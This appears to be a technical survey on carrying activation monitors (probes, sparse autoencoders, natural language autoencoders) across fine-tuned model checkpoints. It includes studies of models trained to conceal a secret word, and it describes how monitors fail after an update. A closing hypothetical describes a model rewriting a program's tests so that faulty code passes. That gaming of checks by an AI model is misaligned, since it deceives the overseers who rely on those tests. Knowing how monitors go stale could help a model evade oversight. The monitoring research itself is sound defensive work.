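Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, offer indirect evidence about training on mathematics. They tracked the region that each concept's activations occupy, using its average direction and its widest angle from that direction, rather than reading the activations as words. Reinforcement learning on mathematical reasoning narrowed the regions of a few concepts at particular layers and left most nearly unchanged. If word readings follow the same pattern, such training should change only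 some words at some layers. Reinforcement learning on questions about images produced similarly localised changes, so the pattern doesn't seem specific to mathematics. However, the widest angle is a fragile measure because it depends on a single extreme example.

### Translators that write sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a short written description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two language models. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation x in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

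average of ‖x − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. Nobody has to label what the activations mean.

Both parts of an NLA start as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one whose activations it reproduces. Training first on summaries of text brings the variance explained to about 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a separate NLA for each of three Claude models. Refitting an NLA to a new checkpoint means training two language models, which takes far more compute than refitting a probe.

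The descriptions can contain information that the model doesn't give when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) had Qwen3-8B guess attributes such as the age group of a blog's author or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, the model guessed more accurately from NLA descriptions of four to eight activations than from the text itself.

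NLA outputs also contain a substantial share of false claims, even for the model the NLA was trained on. For a text about Korean historical records, one NLA's output included a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. An auditor who applies an NLA to a sibling model needs to know the NLA's error rate on the original model first. Otherwise, the auditor could mistake an ordinary false claim for a sign that the NLA is stale.

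### Frozen translators on fine-tuned models

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied four published NLAs unchanged to fine-tuned versions of the chat models they were made for. Each chat model had 20 LoRA versions, and each version had learned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. The researchers measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations:

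activation shift = average squared distance between the two models' activations ÷ variance of the original model's activations on neutral prompts

They first rescaled all activations to the same length. A shift of 1 is about the usual spread between neutral prompts. The table gives median shifts and mean changes in variance explained, on prompts containing a demand for the secret word and on neutral sentences.

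| Chat model | Shift, secret-word prompts | Change in variance explained, secret-word prompts | Shift, neutral prompts | Change in variance explained, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | 0.088 | +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | 0.097 | +0.045 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | 0.101 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | 0.177 | −0.075 |

All four models learned the same task, so the subject of the training can't explain why only the Llama NLA lost so much. Llama's activations moved furthest, and its NLA also lost more per unit of shift (0.28, compared with at most 0.10 for the others). Llama is both the largest model and the only one from its family, so the cause could be size, family or the individual NLA. The Llama NLA also started from a higher level, and even after its largest losses it explained about as much variance as the Qwen NLA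 did on the original Qwen model.

Qwen's score could have risen simply because fine-tuning made its activations more uniform, even if they became no more legible. The score always divides the error by the original model's variance, even when the fine-tuned model's activations vary less.

In every model, activations moved roughly three to five times as far on prompts about the secret word as on neutral prompts. A test on neutral text alone would have missed about three-quarters of the Llama NLA's loss. Tools that read a code model's activations should therefore be tested on code as well as on general text.

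Blasi Núñez and colleagues also applied the Qwen NLA to models trained on other subjects. The NLA's accuracy did not change significantly on a version trained with DPO and LoRA to sound more conversational, or on three LoRA versions trained to give harmful medical, financial or sports advice. It performed too poorly on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to be usable.

That may not be an effect of code, because the coding model also had far more training. Its developers continued training the Qwen2.5 base model on over 5.5 trillion tokens of code-heavy text and then taught it to follow instructions. The coding model shares a base with the chat model the NLA was made for, but does not descend from that chat model. To test the effect of code itself, a researcher would need a conversational model with a similar history and amount of training.

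A good reconstruction also doesn't prove the words are right, because the verbaliser and reconstructor could share an error. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) checked the words directly by applying unchanged verbalisers to 12 LoRA versions of the same four chat models, each trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

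A verbaliser might get such results by inferring the text around an activation. To rule this out, Torrielli and colleagues tested positions where all three versions of a model had identical text containing none of the secret words. The right word still appeared in the descriptions at 12% to 25% of these positions, and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. The verbalisers were therefore using information that fine-tuning had added to the activations. Both teams started from chat models, so their tests don't show whether an NLA trained on a base model would work on its chat version.

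Verbalisers can also describe the difference between two related models. Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and gave the verbaliser the result. This revealed the secret word for most versions, often at tokens before the user's prompt. Some words were false positives, though. With Qwen, "book" appeared in 40% of the results for versions trained on other words.

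Blasi Núñez and colleagues had an AI agent try to work out what each of the three harmful-advice models had learned from narrow training, then had its reports graded from 1 to 5. Reports based on the NLA averaged 2.67, compared with 1.80 when the agent could only question the models. The method from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which combines the logit lens with other tools, averaged 3.55 even though it needs no training.

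Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that improving and deploying monitors that inspect activations directly is becoming more urgent, because capable models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An operator who keeps using an NLA after a model update can at least track the NLA's reconstruction error, which requires no labels and would have exposed the failure on Qwen2.5-Coder.

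## Ways to carry a tool from one checkpoint to another

If post-training changed how a model represents concepts without erasing them, a team can adapt a tool that no longer works well on the new checkpoint, often without any new labels. The methods below are ordered roughly by how much compute they need, from fitting one matrix on unlabelled text to training an SAE for longer. Researchers have tested them mostly on instruction and safety training or on pairs of unrelated models, and hardly at all on models further trained on code.

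### Mapping new activations back to old ones

Realignment leaves the probe alone and corrects its input. The team runs the same prompts through both models, which gives an old activation x and a new activation x′ for each prompt. It then finds the matrix A that minimises

average of ‖Ax′ − x‖²

and applies the frozen probe to Ax′. Nobody has to label the prompts, because the old activation is the target.

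In the earlier example of threatening letters, training on code swapped the two coordinates, so a letter at (3, 1) moved to (1, 3). Applying the matrix A that swaps them back raises the frozen probe's AUC from 0.5 back to 1. The correction adds no computation at run time, because w·(Ax′) equals (Aᵀw)·x′ and the team can store Aᵀw as an ordinary probe.

Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and probe sample, using a separate map for each model, update and layer. The frozen probe needed no repair in 105 of them. Realignment was enough in the other 111, so Duan never needed to recalibrate scores, fit a small classifier on a few labels, or do a full retraining.

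A repair counted as a success if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. This criterion is lenient, but the two most fragile monitors easily exceeded it. Realignment restored the privacy monitor's AUC to between 0.853 and 0.861 at best, compared with 0.855 before the updates. The harmfulness monitor's AUC was 0.951 before the updates and between 0.954 and 0.958 after the repair. As controls, Duan used random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of activations, and both made the probes much worse.

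Duan tested only two chat models, both updated with small adapters. Shire and Kim report less uniform results from a concurrent study of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Realignment closed much of the performance gap between the original probe and a refitted one, but it sometimes fell short of the refitted probe or made the original probe worse.

Realignment doesn't reliably repair the alarm threshold. Duan doesn't specify how to fit the matrix A, so Shire and Kim tried two common methods. Ridge regression allows any matrix but penalises large entries, while orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections. The false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 comparisons with the ridge map, and in 13 of them with the Procrustes map. The frozen probes in these comparisons already had good AUCs, so the experiment can't confirm that realignment restores a lost ranking.

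A simpler method is to keep the probe and reset its threshold. The team scores about 1,000 stored benign prompts on the new model and picks the threshold that 1% of the scores exceed. In nine comparisons, most of them between a base model and its chat version, this brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting the threshold did not always restore the detection rate. In one Mistral-7B comparison, the probe caught 35% of harmful requests at the new threshold, compared with 40% on the original model.

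### A better fit can be a worse map

A map that predicts the old activations more accurately can be worse at transferring probes. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes in all 30 directions between six models from four families, using maps fitted on 600 neutral sentences. Ridge regression, neural networks and other flexible maps predicted held-out activations better than Procrustes did, with an average cosine of 0.66 to 0.71 compared with 0.60. But probes moved with the flexible maps had a median AUC of 0.81 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 for Procrustes.

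Alpman and Altun trace the problem to directions along which neutral text varies little. Errors along these directions add almost nothing to the average error, so ridge regression shrinks the directions. With 20,000 sentences, it shrank the quarter of directions with the least variance about seven times as much as the quarter with the most. A probe may depend on the low-variance directions, which a rotation preserves because it can't shrink anything. Sibling checkpoints are much closer together than unrelated models, so the difference between the ridge and rotation maps may be smaller for them.

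The text used to fit the map also matters. When Alpman and Altun replaced the neutral sentences with a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and ten other languages, results on their four main tasks stayed about the same. But the AUC of a probe that detects prompt injection (text that tries to hijack a model with hidden instructions) rose from 0.78 to 0.89 on an unfamiliar dataset. The gain came from the dialogue and the other languages, not the code. Including code still makes sense for a code model, because none of the probes in that comparison had to detect anything in a program.

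### Predicting which monitors will fail

A team with dozens of monitors may want to know which to test first. Duan trained standard machine-learning models to predict each frozen probe's change in AUC from information available before anyone tests the updated model, including the kind of update, the layer, the probe's original AUC and the distance between the class means. Duan compared these models with lookup tables, which predict the average AUC loss of similar cases. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes.

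| Left out of the predictor's training data | Best lookup table | Learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One monitor | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One of the two models | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The gain for an unseen model was too small to pass the 0.05 margin Duan had set in advance, which is unsurprising with only two models. The first and last rows probably overstate how well the predictor works. Duan counts each LoRA adapter and its merged copy as different updates from different families, so when the adapter is left out, a near-duplicate remains in the training data, which would not be the case for a code-tuned sibling.

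Even a rough ranking can save work. A team that could test only 30% of the cases would find up to 38 percentage points more of the serious drops by using the predictor to choose which cases to test than by using simpler methods. But the predictor can't show that a monitor is safe to leave alone.

### Distances to fixed examples

Another approach changes the probe's input before the model is ever updated. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe an activation by its angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors:

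1. Run k anchor texts through the original model and save their activations a₁ to aₖ.
2. For each new text, with activation x, compute its angle to every anchor, rᵢ = arccos(x·aᵢ / (‖x‖‖aᵢ‖)).
3. Train a linear probe on the k angles instead of on x.
4. After the update, compute the angles from the new model's activations and apply the same probe.

In their preferred version, x and the anchors are long vectors that join the activations from several layers.

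Probes were trained on XSTest for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Qwen2.5, and the models were then fine-tuned on 256 or 512 refusal examples with LoRA or QLoRA. The table shows the frozen probes' average loss in AUC points, where one point is 0.01. The ranges cover the four updates of each model.

| Frozen probe | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one layer | 8.0–9.8 | 4.8–8.1 |
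| Anchored, one layer | 4.0–7.4 | 6.5–13.0 |
| Anchored, six layers joined | 3.3–4.2 | 0.1–1.2 |

Bakker and Louizos compared the updated model's activations with anchors saved from the old model. The usual argument for this method, that rotating all of a model's activations together leaves the angles between them unchanged, can't explain their results, because rotating only the new activations changes their angles to the saved anchors. When they also ran the anchors through the updated model, the six-layer probes did about as well in some cases and worse in others, losing up to 6.5 points on the smaller model.

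Joining the layers seems to matter more than the anchors, since single-layer anchored probes did worse than ordinary ones on the larger model. The comparison doesn't include the natural control, an ordinary probe on all six layers.

The six-layer probe's advantage also comes partly from its better starting point. On the smaller model, it began with an AUC of 0.993, while the single-layer anchored probes averaged 0.938. If the scores are normally distributed, the single-layer probes kept roughly 72% of their class separation in three of the four updates. The same proportional loss would lower the six-layer probe's AUC by about 3 points, close to its actual loss. On the larger model, this calculation predicts losses of 3 to 9 points, more than the six-layer probe actually lost, so it kept a larger share of its separation there than the single-layer probes did.

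Realignment seems to work better than the anchored method between unrelated models. In Alpman and Altun's comparison, Procrustes realignment had a higher AUC than the multi-layer anchored method, by 0.11 with logistic probes and by 0.19 with concept directions. Bakker and Louizos tested the anchored method on a probe that predicts whether a mathematics solution will be correct. When they moved the probe to GPT-OSS-20B, its AUC was 0.52, barely above chance, while a new probe trained on that model reached 0.79.

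### Stitching two models together

Realignment translates activations in one direction only. To move an SAE, a researcher also has to translate its output back. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fit both directions at once:

x_old ≈ D·x_new + d

x_new ≈ U·x_old + u

Training penalises errors in both predictions, and also penalises the maps if a round trip fails to return the original activation. To read the new model with the old SAE, the researcher translates its activation with D, applies the SAE, and translates the copy back with U. In the earlier notation, this is the same as using a new SAE with the following parts:

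| Part of the SAE | Original | Moved to the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder matrix | Wₑ | WₑD |
| Encoder constant | bₑ | Wₑd + bₑ |
| Decoder matrix | W_d | UW_d |
| Decoder constant | b_d | Ub_d + u |

Every feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so its label comes with it, whether or not the label is still right.

Chen and colleagues stitched models of different sizes from the same family, not sibling checkpoints. An SAE moved from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B left 42% of the variance unexplained, compared with 21% on its original model. This is partly because the smaller model's activations have fewer dimensions, so the moved SAE covers only part of the larger model's activation space. Sibling checkpoints normally have the same number of dimensions, so they would avoid this problem.

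The moved SAE was more useful as a starting point for further training. An SAE for Pythia-160M that started from one built for Pythia-70M needed 30% to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance, even including the computation for the stitch.

Between two GPT-2 models, features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features for subject matter, such as food or animals, tended to transfer either very well or very badly. If sibling checkpoints follow the same pattern, a team should check its subject-matter labels first. The division between structure and subject matter is rough, because it relies on a language model to rewrite sentences with the same structure and different content.

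### Training an old SAE a little more

The researchers who ran the first SAE transfer tests in 2024 also adapted their Mistral-7B SAE to the chat version of the model by training it further on the chat model's activations. They used 5 million tokens of general text, while the SAE trained from scratch on the chat model was trained on 800 million. The adapted SAE reconstructed the activations about as well as the one trained from scratch, with fewer active features per token.

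They got this result on the first attempt, without tuning the settings. They did not check whether the features were still interpretable or whether the old descriptions still fitted them. The adaptation used general text, so the result doesn't show how many tokens an SAE would need to learn features for code.

Published SAEs can be awkward to train further. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, trained them on rescaled activations and then folded the scale into the released weights. Anyone who resumes training has to undo this first, without knowing the original constant, or the old settings will no longer suit the data. With the standard SAE objective, multiplying the activations by 100 multiplies the squared error by 10,000 but the sparsity penalty by only 100, which makes the penalty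 far too weak.

### Auditing a code-tuned sibling

Suppose a team monitors a chat model with a probe for harmful requests and an SAE with labelled features. The developer then releases a version of the model trained further on code. The team still has the old model, a set of labelled requests and 1,000 benign prompts. The results below are invented, but they resemble those in the studies above.

The team should first check that the new model descends from the chat model. Qwen2.5-Coder, for example, comes from a separate branch of the base model instead. The team should also compare the tokenizers, chat templates and layers, and give both models the same tokens. If the template has changed, the team can also test with the new one, so that it doesn't mistake a change of format for an effect of training on code.

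The easiest test of the probe is to count false alarms on the benign prompts, separately for conversation and programming. Shire and Kim found that a similar count detected 94% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, while a check based on AUC detected only 2%. Suppose the rate on conversation stays near 1%, and the rate on programming requests rises from 2% in the old model to 6% in the new one. The threshold was already loose for programming in the old model, and the update caused the rise from 2% to 6%.

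Next, the team measures the frozen probe's AUC on labelled requests, including requests for malware and other harmful code. Suppose the AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.86, and a refitted probe reaches 0.93. Then 0.07 of the drop is due to staleness and 0.02 to lost legibility. If the frozen probe's AUC had stayed at 0.95, the team would only need to recheck the threshold. If the refitted probe had also fallen to 0.86, neither realignment nor refitting would help much, and the team should try other layers or move the probe from the template tokens to the request itself. Real code training could well produce a mixture of these problems, as it did in Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiment.

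This table compares the repairs, assuming that realignment brings the AUC to 0.92, that the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, and that the team resets the threshold to a 1% false-alarm rate each time.

| Repair | AUC | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| None needed (old model) | 0.95 | 50% |
| New threshold only | 0.86 | 21% |
| Realignment and new threshold | 0.92 | 37% |
| Refitted probe and new threshold | 0.93 | 41% |

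All four rows have the same false-alarm rate, so a team that checked only that rate would miss the loss of detection. The team also has to measure detection on labelled harmful requests.

This team should refit its probe. Its labels describe the requests, so they remain valid after the model is updated. Alpman and Altun also recommend retraining whenever the labelled texts are available. On their four main tasks, a probe moved from another model was worth only about 4 to 57 labelled examples on the new one. Realignment makes more sense when the labelled data are private or deleted, or when one map can serve many probes.

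A probe trained on labels that describe the model's behaviour, such as whether it will give in to a user's mistaken opinion, needs fresh labels for the new model, which may give in to different users. In one of Alpman and Altun's tests of such a probe, disagreement between the two models' labels accounted for 98% of the loss.

The team resets the threshold last, because every change to the probe changes its scores. The benign prompts used to set it should match the new model's real traffic, which will probably contain more code. When Alpman and Altun set a threshold for 5% false alarms on one collection of prompts, it flagged 31% of the benign prompts in another.

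For the SAE, the team measures the share of variance unexplained on the same conversations and programs in both models. Suppose the results are:

| Text | Chat model | Code-tuned sibling |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Programs | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The SAE was already 10 points worse on programs before the update, so it lacked some features for code. The update added 11 points on programs but only 2 on conversations.

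Even where the copy is good, the labels need a separate test. The team can correlate each feature's strength in the two models token by token, as in the earlier comparison of the mathematics and Python models. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) counts a feature as damaged if this correlation is below 0.5. That cut-off comes from work on compressed models, so here it only helps decide which features to inspect first. The team should compute the correlations separately for conversations and programs, because a feature can be stable on one and not on the other.

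Someone then has to read the passages that activate each flagged feature most strongly in the new model. A feature labelled "threats to kill" might now respond to instructions for killing a computer process. If it already did so in the old model, the label was always too narrow. If not, feature drift has made the label wrong, and the team should rename the feature or stop using it.

If the SAE reconstructs the new model's activations on programs too poorly, the team can train it further on a mixture of conversations and code run through that model. This improves the reconstruction but may change what a feature responds to, so the team should then repeat the label test, comparing the old SAE on the old model with the adapted SAE on the new one.

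These repairs can still miss concepts that the old tools never covered. Realignment is especially likely to miss them because it fits the new activations to the old ones and drops whatever has no counterpart. An adapted SAE has no extra features, so it can represent a new concept only by changing an existing feature. To look for new concepts, the team can read the passages where the SAE's error grew most between the two models, or train a second SAE on what the first one fails to reconstruct. Suppose those passages show the new model rewriting a program's tests so that a faulty program passes. A probe trained on harmful requests can't be expected to flag this, so the team would have to collect and label examples and fit a new probe.
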